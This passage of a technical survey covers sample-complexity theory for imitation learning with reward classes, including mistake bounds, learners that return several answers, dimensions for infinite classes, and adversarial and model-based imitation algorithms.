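(1 + 2η) · (the expert's total shortfall) + log₂|R|/η.

A large step size reduces the last term but increases the effect of the expert's errors. The best choice depends on how good the expert is. Let Δ be a limit, which the learner sets in advance, on how far the expert's value falls short of the best possible. The gap after N demonstrations is then, up to constants, at most

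√(Δ ln(|R|/δ)/N) + ln(|R|/δ)/N.

The bound has the fast rate when Δ is zero and the slow rate when Δ is large. The table gives the number of demonstrations that the theorem's constants imply for a million rewards, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Limit on the expert's shortfall, Δ | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 0 (optimal expert) | 5,300 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 138,000 |
| 1 (any expert) | 1.3 million |

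The last figure is very pessimistic. By the Hoeffding calculation for finite classes, a learner that knows how often each question occurs can estimate any expert's value under every candidate reward from about 14,000 demonstrations. The constants in the theorem account for most of the difference.

The slow rate is unavoidable for experts of unknown quality. Chakraborty and Ma note that a learner that gives one answer per question can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. Suppose, for example, that there is a single question with two possible answers, only one of them correct, and that the expert is right 52 per cent of the time. To come within 0.01 of the expert, the learner must be right at least 51 per cent of the time, so it has to work out which answer the expert prefers. This takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence, whereas one would be enough if the expert were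 always right.

Joshi and colleagues improved their guarantee for suboptimal experts over time. In slides from October 2025, they bounded the learner's error rate by five times the expert's, plus a term of order log₂|R|/N. If the expert is wrong 10 per cent of the time, this bound allows the learner to be wrong half the time, even with unlimited data. Under the later theorem, the learner's disadvantage relative to the expert shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

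The weight-update rule can also replace maximum likelihood when the learner knows a policy class and the expert is optimal. The learner only has to turn each policy into an artificial reward, as in the proof that reward realizability is weaker. For a million policies and the same targets, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for maximum likelihood requires about 2,100 demonstrations, compared with 5,300 for the weight-update rule. The weaker assumption thus increases the number of demonstrations required by a constant factor. The fast rate for maximum likelihood applies here even if the expert randomises, because an optimal expert only randomises among equally good answers, and the proportions in which the learner chooses them don't affect its reward.

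### Candidate rewards as features

While preparing their paper, Joshi and colleagues learned of Syed and Schapire's work and found that the older method already does much of what theirs does. To apply it, they use each candidate reward as a feature, so the true reward is a weighted sum in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A policy's feature expectations are then its values under the candidate rewards, so a policy that does at least as well as the expert on every feature also does at least as well under every reward in R.

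The weight-update rule also has the same structure as MWAL, Syed and Schapire's algorithm, but it compares the learner with the expert using only two answers to a single question in each iteration. MWAL has to go through the data again in every iteration to estimate the average value of its current policy under every reward.

Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's theorem, adapted to one-step tasks, gives a gap of order √(ln(|R|/δ)/N) for any expert. Their own rule improves this to ln(|R|/δ)/N for an optimal expert, because the learner can rule out every reward under which the expert's answer is not the best, and doesn't need to estimate those rewards any further. By contrast, an average over N answers typically has an error of order 1/√N.

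MWAL has its own advantage when the expert is poor. Its guarantee includes the margin v*, the amount by which some mixture of policies beats the expert under every candidate reward. The theorem for the weight-update rule has no such term and guarantees only performance close to the expert's.

A 2025 method by Moulin, Neu and Viano puts weights on policies instead of rewards. Joshi and colleagues estimate that, for one-step tasks, the number of demonstrations it would need grows as 1/ε⁴ and with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For answers of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 10,800. Joshi and colleagues do not know whether methods that put weights on policies can avoid this dependence on the number of possible answers.

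### The cost of searching over rewards and answers

The main objection to the weight-update rule is that nobody could run it on a realistic reward class. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a direct implementation needs time and memory proportional to |R|. A scoring model with only two 32-bit parameters defines up to 2^64 rewards. By the theorem for optimal experts, about 15,000 demonstrations would be enough to learn with this class, but a direct implementation would have to store and update a weight for each reward, up to about 18 quintillion in total.

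Even with few candidate rewards, the learner has to find the answer with the highest weighted reward among all possible answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, but a language model's answer is a whole text. There are far too many texts to compare one by one, and the rule provides no way to build the best one token by token.

Counting rewards also becomes uninformative for large models. For a scoring network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the same formula gives about 7 trillion demonstrations, which doesn't explain why fine-tuning works with far fewer. Counting policies has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer policy realizability.

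The paper reports no experiments and leaves open which reward class a developer should use. Pretraining a language model gives a developer a policy but not a set of candidate rewards. Joshi and colleagues ask whether that policy could help construct a reward class, and when a method based on a reward class would do better than maximum likelihood.

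## Returning several answers, and classes that are infinite

The weight-update rule gives one answer to each question, but some users can use several. A proof checker can test ten attempted proofs and keep a valid one, and a programmer can run several candidate programs against the same tests. Benchmarks for such uses often apply a score called pass@k, which is the highest reward among the k answers returned. The training data still contain one expert answer per question, but the value gap now compares the best of the learner's k answers with the expert's single answer.

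### Several answers and an optimal expert

Joshi and colleagues extend their rule to a learner that returns k answers. As before, the learner first picks the answer allowed by the keys with the largest total weight. It then sets those keys aside and repeats the rule with the remaining keys until it has k answers. After seeing the expert's answer, it sets the weight of every key that disallows that answer to zero. If a key allows the expert's answer but none of the learner's, the learner multiplies that key's weight by k + 1.

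The total weight still never increases. Let u be the weight of the keys that allow the expert's answer but none of the learner's. The learner could have picked the expert's answer at each of its k choices, so each answer it picked must satisfy keys that no earlier pick satisfied, of weight at least u, that disallow the expert's answer. These keys lose at least ku in total, while the keys that allow only the expert's answer gain exactly ku. The learner makes a mistake when all k of its answers are wrong. After M mistakes, the true key's weight is (k + 1)^M. This cannot exceed |R|, so M is at most the logarithm of |R| to base k + 1. For a million keys, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes with one answer, 9 with three and 6 with nine.

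No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Suppose each question has 2k possible answers, only one of them correct, and the answer to one question gives no information about the others. If a question isn't in the demonstrations, a method that returns k answers includes the correct one at most half the time. A million keys can cover every combination of answers to about 20 questions with two possible answers each (k = 1), but to only 6 questions with ten (k = 5). A larger k therefore leaves fewer independent questions to learn.

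As the number of answers k grows, the number of demonstrations needed falls less sharply than the number of mistakes. Joshi and colleagues' bound on the gap is the mistake bound plus 4 ln(2/δ), all divided by N, and 4 ln(2/δ) doesn't depend on k. For a million rewards and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 500 demonstrations with three answers and 360 with 99.

### Imperfect experts and the second answer

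Joshi and colleagues left open whether a similar improvement is possible when the expert makes mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma prove that it is, and that a second answer also brings a larger benefit.

Their example has one question and two possible answers, and the expert gives the correct one with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that returns one answer needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to detect this slight preference, as in the earlier case of an expert that is right 52 per cent of the time. A learner that returns two answers can return both, so it always includes the correct one and needs no demonstrations.

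Returning two answers also helps when there are too many possibilities to cover. Suppose the expert gives the correct answer with probability p, and the learner draws two answers independently, each correct with probability f. At least one is correct with probability 2f − f². If f = p, this exceeds the expert's accuracy by p(1 − p), which leaves room for estimation error. With p = 0.52, the learner matches the expert once f reaches 0.31, so it needs only a rough estimate of the expert's behavior.

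The comparison favours the learner, because the expert has only one attempt. An expert with two independent attempts at p = 0.52 would get at least one right 77 per cent of the time. The score also assumes that someone can pick out the best answer afterwards, which is reasonable for programs with good tests but much less so for essays. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the effect of an unreliable checker.

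Drawing from recorded frequencies does not work for questions that the recordings lack, so the general method again relies on the reward class. It picks its k answers greedily, as Joshi and colleagues' method does, but updates the weights more gently:

- If a key allows the expert's answer but none of the learner's, its weight grows by a factor of 1 + k/4.
- If a key allows at least one of the learner's answers but not the expert's, its weight shrinks by a factor of 3/4.
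- All other weights stay the same.

No weight reaches zero, so a bad demonstration cannot eliminate the true key. The neglected keys gain ku/4, and the keys that only the learner satisfies lose at least as much, so the total weight again never increases.

Suppose that, under the true key, the learner fails where the expert succeeds on B questions and succeeds where the expert fails on A questions. The true key's weight is then (1 + k/4)^B · (3/4)^A, which is at most |R|. When k is at least 2, the growth factor is at least 3/2, so one increase more than cancels one decrease. It follows that

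B − A ≤ ln|R| / ln(1 + k/4).

With a million keys, a learner that returns two answers per question gets at most 34 fewer questions right than the expert, regardless of how long the sequence is or how poor the expert is. With ten answers per question, the limit is 11.

The argument fails for k = 1, where the factors are 5/4 and 3/4, so one increase followed by one decrease multiplies the weight by 15/16. The true key's weight can keep shrinking while the learner and the expert perform equally well, so the limit on its weight no longer restricts how far the learner falls behind. No other factors solve this, because with one answer the weight must not grow by a larger proportion than it shrinks.

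For reward functions with values between 0 and 1, the method divides the range into L equal steps and keeps a weight for each pair of a reward function and a step. An answer satisfies a pair if its value under that reward function reaches that step. Rounding loses at most 1/L of reward per question.

As with a single answer, the learner saves its policy before each demonstration and later picks one saved policy at random, now returning that policy's whole set of k answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap is at most

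[3 ln|R| / ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1] / N.

This is the fast rate, and it holds for any expert. Unlike the single-answer rule, the method does not require knowing how good the expert is. Chakraborty and Ma also prove a lower bound that matches this rate up to constants and holds even for optimal experts, so a poor expert does not worsen the rate once the learner may return two answers.

Chakraborty and Ma show that a larger class makes the slow rate worse for a learner that returns one answer. In one example, a million examiners each accept one of two answers to each question, chosen as if by coin toss. The expert agrees with one of the examiners 52 per cent of the time. No single policy can agree with more than 2,500 of them at least 51 per cent of the time, so a learner that has to come within 0.01 of the expert must rule out nearly all of the others. Each demonstration reveals very little about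 which examiner the expert favours, and by their argument the learner needs at least about 6,000 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence. A learner that returns both answers satisfies every examiner immediately.

### One unknown reward or every reward at once

These guarantees hold for one reward fixed in advance. The same method works under robust evaluation, where one policy has to match the expert under every reward in the class. Applying the method's guarantee to each reward with failure probability δ/|R| replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(|R|/δ) in the bound. The table shows the resulting numbers of demonstrations for a million rewards and ε = δ = 0.05.

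| Answers returned | One reward, fixed in advance | Every reward in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 560 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 380 | 1,200 |

Under either requirement, returning two answers still gives the fast rate, while returning one can require the slow rate. But the division by ln k largely disappears when the policy has to satisfy every reward. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, for imperfect experts and a target ε well below 1/k, some classes require on the order of ln(|R|/δ)/ε demonstrations regardless of k.

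The proof arranges the questions in groups of k. In each group, every key restricts one question to a single answer out of 2k and accepts any answer to the rest. To satisfy a key fixed in advance, the learner needs to have seen only the questions that key restricts. To satisfy all keys, it has to see every question in the group, because for any question it misses, some key allows only the expert's answer. Seeing all k questions takes about ln k times as many demonstrations as seeing a particular one, which cancels the reduction from returning k answers. For less demanding targets, the effect of k is still unknown.

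If the expert is optimal under every reward in the class, the learner needs no demonstrations. Such an expert can exist only if almost every question has an answer that is best under all the candidate rewards at once. The learner has access to these rewards, so it can add them up and return the answer with the highest total. For example, if one reward's answer key accepts answers 1 and 2 and another's accepts 2 and 3, the learner returns 2. This works even with a single answer per question. Assuming that the expert is optimal only under the true reward is much weaker, because different answers may be best under the other candidates.

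### Infinite classes and the mistake dimension

All of these bounds contain ln|R|, which is infinite if, for example, the scoring network has real-valued weights. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and key n allows only "yes" to question n and only "no" to every other question. There are infinitely many keys, but a learner that says "no" until the expert says "yes" makes at most one mistake.

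In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) replace the number of keys with a dimension that measures this difficulty directly. The dimension is defined by a game in which an adversary chooses questions one by one and shows one answer to each after the learner has replied. At the end, the adversary must name a key in the class that allows every answer it showed. The dimension is the largest number of the learner's answers that the adversary can ensure this key disallows, whatever the learner does. For the numbered questions, it is 1. Pour and colleagues prove that the dimension gives the best possible mistake bound for deterministic learners when the true key is in the class. Saving the learner's policies as before then gives an average error rate of at most the dimension divided by N.

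A class can have an infinite dimension and still be learnable from random demonstrations. Suppose each question is a number between 0 and 1, and each key has a cut-off above which only "yes" is correct and below which only "no" is. An adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval and contradict every answer, so the dimension is infinite. With random questions, a learner can make mistakes only between the largest recorded "no" and the smallest recorded "yes", and the probability that a new question falls there shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

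### When demonstrations reveal too little

In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study which classes are learnable from random questions when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. They compare learning from demonstrations with learning from full answer sets, which list every correct answer to each training question. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning means achieving an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

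If the number of possible answers is finite, a class is learnable from full answer sets exactly when its generalised Natarajan dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of questions that can each be given a list of possible answer sets so that two conditions hold. The sets in each list have no answer in common, and every way of picking one set per question occurs in some key in the class. If a class consists of all keys that assign either {1, 2} or {1, 3} to each question, its dimension is zero because 1 is always correct. If the sets are {1} and {2} instead, the dimension equals the number of questions.

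This condition is not enough when the learner sees only demonstrations. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, every key but one allows the answer 1 to all questions, plus either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The remaining key allows exactly 2 and 3 everywhere. If the learner sees all the correct answers to a single question, it knows which kind of key is the true one, and can then always answer 1 if the key allows it and always answer 2 otherwise. But an expert that never answers 1 can produce the same demonstrations under both kinds of key, so the learner cannot tell from any number of them whether 1 is always correct or always wrong on new questions.

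Whether a class can be learned from demonstrations depends on the intersections of its keys. An answer that several keys allow is a valid demonstration under each of them, so a learner that sees only such answers must do well under all of those keys at once. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its keys are learnable from full answer sets. In the example, intersecting {1, 2} with {2, 3} leaves {2}, and intersecting {1, 3} with {2, 3} leaves {3}. These results can occur in any combination across questions, so the intersections have infinite dimension if there are infinitely many questions.

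If several keys, each with at most ℓ answers, have no answer in common, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of them also have no answer in common, so there is no need to check intersections of more than ℓ + 1 keys. Checking pairs may not be enough. For example, any two of the keys {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share an answer, but no answer is in all three.

Even a learnable infinite class can require far more demonstrations than a finite one. If the intersections have dimension d, about d/ε^ℓ demonstrations are enough, up to logarithms, where ε is the error and ℓ is the number of correct answers per question. Hanneke and colleagues construct classes that need this many. With three correct answers per question, reducing the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent can take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about 10 times as many examples if each one shows every correct answer. These are worst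 cases, and for other classes with the same dimension the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε, up to logarithms. For long texts, which have an enormous number of correct answers, the general bound is too large to be useful, but the bound for finite classes does not depend on that number.

When there are infinitely many possible answers, Hanneke and colleagues use a packed dimension instead. It is defined using a finite list of keys, restricted to n questions. A conflict at a question is a group of at most ℓ + 1 keys that agree on the other questions but share no correct answer to this one. The packed dimension is the largest n for which some list has, at every question, non-overlapping conflicts that cover at least a fixed fraction of its keys. For example, there are four keys that allow only 1 or only 2 as the answer to each of two questions. At either question, these keys form two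 conflicting pairs, so the dimension is 2. A class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when its intersections have a finite packed dimension.

All of this assumes a fixed limit ℓ on the number of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, without such a limit, no dimension determined by a class's finite subclasses is finite for exactly the learnable classes.

### When no key describes the correct answers

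The results for infinite classes also assume that the true key is in the class. Pour and colleagues drop this assumption but still assume that the expert is correct. The learner is compared with the best key in the class, where a key is wrong on a question if its answer set differs from the true one. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the best key's. With demonstrations alone, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even for a class of three keys whose mistake dimension is 1.

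A small class from Hanneke and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It has one question and three keys, which allow {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose the set of correct answers is {2, 3} two-thirds of the time and {1} otherwise, and the expert picks evenly from whichever set applies. The demonstrations then show 1, 2 and 3 equally often. They would look the same if the single correct answer were 2 or 3 instead of 1, with the other two forming the pair. In each of these three cases, the best key is wrong a third of the time. A learner cannot distinguish the cases from the demonstrations, so its error rate averages 4/9 across them. In at least one case, its error rate therefore exceeds the best key's by at least 1/9, however many demonstrations it has.

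This does not contradict the guarantees for imperfect experts, where the expert may be wrong but the true reward is in the class, and the learner competes with the expert under that reward. Pour and colleagues object that judging a learner by the reward that best fits the demonstrations can give credit for wrong answers, because a reward that accepts every answer fits perfectly. This objection applies when the true reward is outside the class. If the true reward is in the class, the guarantee of Joshi and colleagues covers it along with all the other candidates.

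Hanneke and colleagues identify which classes remain learnable from demonstrations without the true key, provided the class contains two keys that each allow one answer per question and never the same one. Two conditions are then necessary and sufficient:

- On every question, a key with several correct answers allows every answer that some other key gives as its only correct one.
- After a single new symbol replaces every set of two or more answers, the class has a finite DS dimension. This is the largest n for which some finite collection of answer patterns on n questions contains, for each pattern and each question, another pattern that differs only there. The four patterns of 1 and 2 on two questions give a dimension of 2.

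If the learner also finds out after each question whether its own answer was correct, Pour and colleagues show that its regret over T questions is at most of order √(T log T), for a fixed finite set of possible answers and a class whose mistake dimension under this feedback is finite. If the learner sees every correct answer, its regret for their three-key class stays below a constant.

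## Multi-step tasks in which the learner can act in the environment

Steering a car affects where it will be a second later, whereas a model's answer to one question does not affect which question comes next. In tasks like driving, a reward class alone is not enough, because the learner also has to find out where its actions lead. Suppose it can do so by trying out policies. It sees the states it reaches but no rewards, and it knows that the true reward belongs to some class R, which may be as broad as all the functions a given neural network can compute.

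Many methods for this setting belong to a family called adversarial imitation learning. They repeat a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Find the reward in R that best separates the learner from the expert, which is the one under which the expert's recordings outscore the learner's runs by the most.
3. Improve the policy under that reward by reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1.

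Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and MWAL are loops of this kind for linear rewards. Ho and Ermon's practical algorithm, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as the reward.

The loop may never converge if the reward and the policy are each fully optimized against the other. In the two-action task, where the expert picks a and b equally often, a learner that always picks a leads to a reward for b. The learner then switches to b, the reward switches to a, and the cycle repeats. One remedy is to change the reward gradually with a no-regret method, whose average loss over many rounds is almost as low as that of the best single choice in hindsight. MWAL does this and draws its final policy at random from the policies of all the rounds. Swamy and colleagues instead add a bonus for randomness to the policy step, which yields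 a single policy. They prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the horizon and with the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions.

### Matching rewards or value functions

The loop compares the expert and the learner by their average rewards. Suppose it stops when, for every reward in R, the expert's average reward per step exceeds the learner's by at most ε. Over H steps,

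V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*) ≤ max over r in R of [V(expert, r) − V(learner, r)] ≤ εH.

The first inequality follows from reward realizability, and the second from multiplying the difference per step by the number of steps. The bound applies to every algorithm that reaches this stopping point, in tasks with any number of states.

Swamy and colleagues compare this with two ways of matching value functions, which score an action by its reward plus everything a given policy would collect afterwards. Both come from a standard identity. Imagine a run that follows the expert for the first h steps and the learner from then on. Moving the switch one step later changes the value by the difference between the expert's action and the learner's at that step, scored by the learner's value function Q. Adding up all the switches gives

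V(expert, r*) − V(learner, r*) = Σ average over the expert's states of [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)].

The average is over the expert's states, so a learner with only recordings can minimise the worst case of this sum over a class of value functions. Behaviour cloning is one such method. But a value function can be as large as H, so a mismatch of ε, as a fraction of that range, can add εH to the sum at every step, or εH² in total. The class also has to contain the value functions of every policy the learner might adopt, so it is usually far more complicated than R.

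If the learner acts first and the expert then takes over, the result is a similar sum over the learner's states, scored by the expert's value function. To compute it, the learner has to run its own policy and ask what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches. Each term is at most C, the largest loss in total reward that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

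| What the learner matches | Access it needs besides recordings | Bound on the gap, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The environment | εH |
| Value functions in the expert's states | None | εH² |
| Value functions in the learner's states | The environment and answers from the expert | εCH |

A task with a cliff shows why the first two bounds differ. The expert walks along the edge and never falls. A wrong action drops the walker to the bottom, and it loses 1 unit of reward at that step and at every remaining step. Suppose the task lasts H = 100 steps and the learner's average mismatch with the expert is at most ε = 0.001 per step. A learner that matches rewards can fall at the first step in only 0.1 per cent of runs, because one of the rewards penalises every step at the bottom. It loses 0.1 on average. If the learner instead matches value functions in the expert's states, steps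 at the bottom don't count towards the mismatch, because the expert is never there. This learner can fall at the first step in 10 per cent of runs, and so lose 10 on average, with the same mismatch of 0.001.

The linear bound is weaker than it looks, because a fixed ε can be harder to reach in a longer task. If the learner takes the wrong action with probability 0.001 at every step along the edge, it loses about 4.9 on average, or a mismatch of 0.049 per step. To keep the mismatch constant as the cliff path gets longer, the learner must make mistakes less often. Asking the expert does not help here either, because nobody can climb back up, so C is about as large as H. In tasks where the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, C is small and the third bound is also linear.

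Matching rewards can also take much more computation than matching value functions. In a tree-shaped task with two actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion paths, and a learner that matches rewards may have to search all of them to find the one the expert takes. A learner that matches value functions in the expert's states only has to choose between two actions at each of the 30 steps.

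Swamy and colleagues' reward-matching algorithm outperformed GAIL on every task in their experiments with simulated robots. On a running robot, it needed far less data than behaviour cloning, although cloning also succeeded with enough data. A toy task with a drone in a forest illustrates the effect of choosing the right reward class. The expert dodges trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, so a learner that matches its average action flies straight into them. Corrections from the expert do not help, because they average out in the same way. The drone gets through the forest when the reward class scores only whether it swerves, regardless of direction.

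### How many demonstrations a general reward class requires

The mismatch ε combines several kinds of error, including the error from having only N demonstrations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, separate the contribution of the demonstrations from that of the environment. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, produces a reward r(k) and a policy π(k) in each round k. Write G(k, r) for the expert's lead over π(k) under reward r. Averaged over the rounds, the value gap is

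average of G(k, r*) = average of [G(k, r*) − G(k, r(k))] + average of G(k, r(k)).

The first average on the right is the reward error. It is large if the true reward separates the expert from the learner much better than the rewards the algorithm chose. A no-regret method keeps it small if the recordings give a good estimate of the expert's value under every reward in R. The second average is the policy error, which is the learner's shortfall under the rewards the algorithm chose. Because those rewards are known, reducing this error is ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires interaction with the environment but no more demonstrations.

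For the policy step, OPT-AIL fits a value function to all the runs so far, with a bonus for functions that promise a high total reward. The bonus makes the learner explore actions whose consequences are still uncertain. Up to constants and logarithms of other quantities, the algorithm needs

H² ln|R| / ε² demonstrations and H⁴ d ln(|Q||R|) / ε² runs in the environment,

where Q is a class of value functions and d measures how hard the environment is to explore. Here |R| and |Q| count the functions available at a single step. For an infinite class, the number of functions needed to approximate all the others closely replaces the count.

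The required number of demonstrations has the same form as in the earlier Hoeffding calculation for known dynamics. By this bound, a learner that doesn't know the dynamics therefore has to interact with the environment but needs hardly any extra demonstrations. The bound also assumes that Q contains the optimal value function for every reward in R. A further assumption concerns the Bellman backup, which rescores each action as its immediate reward plus the average of the best score available in the next state. Applying it to any function in Q must give another function in Q.

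Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the class of value functions with a class P of candidate dynamics that contains the true dynamics. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, updates the reward in much the same way as OPT-AIL. It then keeps every candidate that fits the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one. From these candidates, it chooses the dynamics, together with a policy, that give the highest predicted value under the current reward. If the policy's true value is lower than predicted, running the policy produces evidence against those dynamics.

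They scale rewards so that no run can earn more than 1 in total. Let v be the variance of the expert's total reward from run to run, under the candidate reward that makes it largest. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, MB-AIL needs

v ln|R| / ε² + ln|R| / ε demonstrations.

For a million rewards and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1,700 if v is ¼, its maximum, and about 330 if v is 0.01. On the same scale, OPT-AIL's bound is ln|R|/ε², or about 5,500. Both bounds depend on the size of the reward class in the same way, so the improvement comes from the variance.

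Li and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of v/ε² demonstrations in some tasks, even if it can interact with the environment. Their lower bound also contains a term with ln²|R|, but this term does not grow as ε shrinks. The upper bound for their algorithm is larger than v/ε² by a factor of ln|R|, which is about 14 for a million rewards but about 22 million for a scoring network with a million 32-bit weights. They suspect that this factor is hard to remove, since a similar factor of ln|Π| separates the upper and lower bounds for cloning an expert that randomises. In Chakraborty and Ma's example with a million examiners, a larger class does increase the number of demonstrations, which suggests that some classes require the factor.

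### Demonstrations for the reward, interaction for the dynamics

The size of P does not appear in MB-AIL's bound on demonstrations. It appears in the bound on interaction, whose main term is

w (d ln|P| + ln|R|) / ε² runs,

where w is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy the algorithm may choose, and d again measures the difficulty of exploration. Li and colleagues conclude that demonstrations serve to estimate the reward and interaction serves to learn the dynamics. "Estimating the reward" does not mean identifying r*. It means estimating how well the expert does under each candidate. If R contains only one reward, there is nothing to estimate, and the learner needs interaction but no demonstrations.

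The lower bound uses a task in which the first action has two parts. One part affects the chance of reaching a state that gives rewards, and the other affects how large those rewards are. A learner that tries out actions without seeing rewards can discover which choice of the first part makes that state more likely, but it can learn about the second part only from the expert's choices.

The division of labour is not strict, because the demonstrations also show which first part the expert chose. The main term of the lower bound on interaction therefore contains a factor of e^(−N) for N demonstrations, which is about one in 500 million when N is 20. Another term shrinks more slowly with N, but it also shrinks as ε falls. When Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL's use of interaction as nearly optimal, they mean for learners with few demonstrations. A learner with enough demonstrations can clone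 the expert without any interaction.

Whether cloning or adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations depends on the sizes of the classes and on where the randomness comes from.

| Expert | Dynamics | Demonstrations for cloning | Demonstrations for MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises | Random or deterministic | v ln\|Π\| / ε² | v ln\|R\| / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | ln\|Π\| / ε | v ln\|R\| / ε² |
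| Deterministic | Deterministic | ln\|Π\| / ε | ln\|R\| / ε |

In the middle row, cloning has the better rate because it only has to copy actions, so it isn't affected by how lucky the expert was in the recorded runs. That luck does affect MB-AIL's estimate of the expert's average total reward. However, cloning may need fewer demonstrations only when ε is very small. If ln|Π| is 1,000 times ln|R| and v is 0.1, ε must be below about 0.0001.

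Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of MB-AIL on three simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations for each. The table gives total rewards, averaged over three random seeds.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

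MB-AIL also needed fewer interaction steps than OPT-AIL, about 60,000 instead of 210,000 on Hopper and 120,000 instead of 320,000 on Walker2d. GAIL and OPT-AIL also learn a reward, so the large difference on Humanoid is better evidence that learning the dynamics helps than that a reward class does.

Another experiment varied the sizes of the reward and policy networks. On Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width lowered it to 705. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reward classes are typically much smaller than policy classes. The evidence is indirect, because the cuts were unequal and a policy network that is too small may be unable to control the robot however much data it has. Their gridworld experiments tested the theory more directly by varying the reward class itself,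 and showed that a smaller class could improve the learned policy.

### Fast rates for linear rewards

Both algorithms have the slow rate when total rewards vary from run to run. The fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for linear rewards applies to the divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's. They assume that the learner can compute the best policy for any weights, from known dynamics or by reinforcement learning. The best policy is the one that maximizes total reward plus a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, so each reward has exactly one best policy. For example, acting completely at random is the only optimal policy for the zero reward, whereas every policy would be optimal without the bonus.

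The learner picks the weights under which the expert's recordings fall least short of the best possible total, and then follows the best policy for those weights. The analysis makes two main assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and both the features and the weights are bounded.
- Changing the weights in any direction changes the best policy. A list that contains the same feature twice violates this, although the analysis can be adapted by ignoring redundant directions.

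The expert's policy does not have to be the best one for any weights in the class.

Under the second assumption, the shortfall is a bowl-shaped function of the weights with a single minimum. Estimating the expert's feature expectations from N recorded runs gives an error of about 1/√N, which moves the minimum by a distance of the same order. Near the minimum, the shortfall grows with the square of the distance, so the extra shortfall is only of order 1/N. This extra shortfall equals β times the extra Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the extra divergence also has the fast rate once N is large enough. The squared error of the weights has the same rate when it is measured so that directions with a strong effect on behaviour count most.

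If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert's policy is best for some weights in the class, the divergence is of order d/N. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this case. The upper bound is larger with random dynamics, and the paper leaves open whether a practical algorithm can avoid the increase.

These rates matter most when the goal is to recover the weights themselves. They do not generally carry over to the value gap, because an expert that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus always randomises.

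For a test reward inside the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the value gap directly instead. The argument is the one for estimating the expert's value under every reward, with an additional term for the bonus:

V(expert, r) − V(learner, r) ≤ β · (range of possible entropies) + 2 · (largest estimation error over the class).

The estimation error again shrinks at the slow rate, 1/√N, but the entropy term does not shrink with more data. In a task with 10 steps and four actions, entropy lies between 0 and about 13.9, so β = 0.01 can leave a permanent gap of up to 0.14. The learner can avoid this gap by reducing β in proportion to 1/√N or setting it to zero.

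The direct bound has an advantage over cloning because it does not require the learner to reproduce the expert's runs. The paper cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in the worst case, errors from cloning with smooth policies grow exponentially with the horizon. A learner that knows the dynamics and the reward class avoids this growth if it can estimate the expert's value under every reward in the class.

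### When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy

Sometimes the learner has the right reward class but cannot act like the expert. Examples are the car that cannot read hand gestures and a robot with weaker joints than the person it imitates. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study this case, in which r* belongs to R but the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class Π. The worst-case gap over R still bounds the value gap, but the learner may no longer be able to reduce that bound to zero.

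The main obstacle is computation, not the number of demonstrations. If the learner knows the dynamics and Π is finite, a method called STILE compares every pair of policies in Π and picks one whose occupancy measure is close to that of the demonstrations. The chosen policy's value gap is at most a multiple of the distance between the expert and the closest policy in Π, plus an estimation error of order √(ln|Π|/N). But comparing every pair is impossible when the policies are neural networks.

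No other method can be efficient in every such task. Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that there are tasks with H steps and two actions in which finding a policy within ¼ of optimal takes a number of queries proportional to the size of Π, which can be 2^H, or about 10^15 for 50 steps. This holds even if the learner can see rewards in a simulator and ask how much reward the expert would get after any action.

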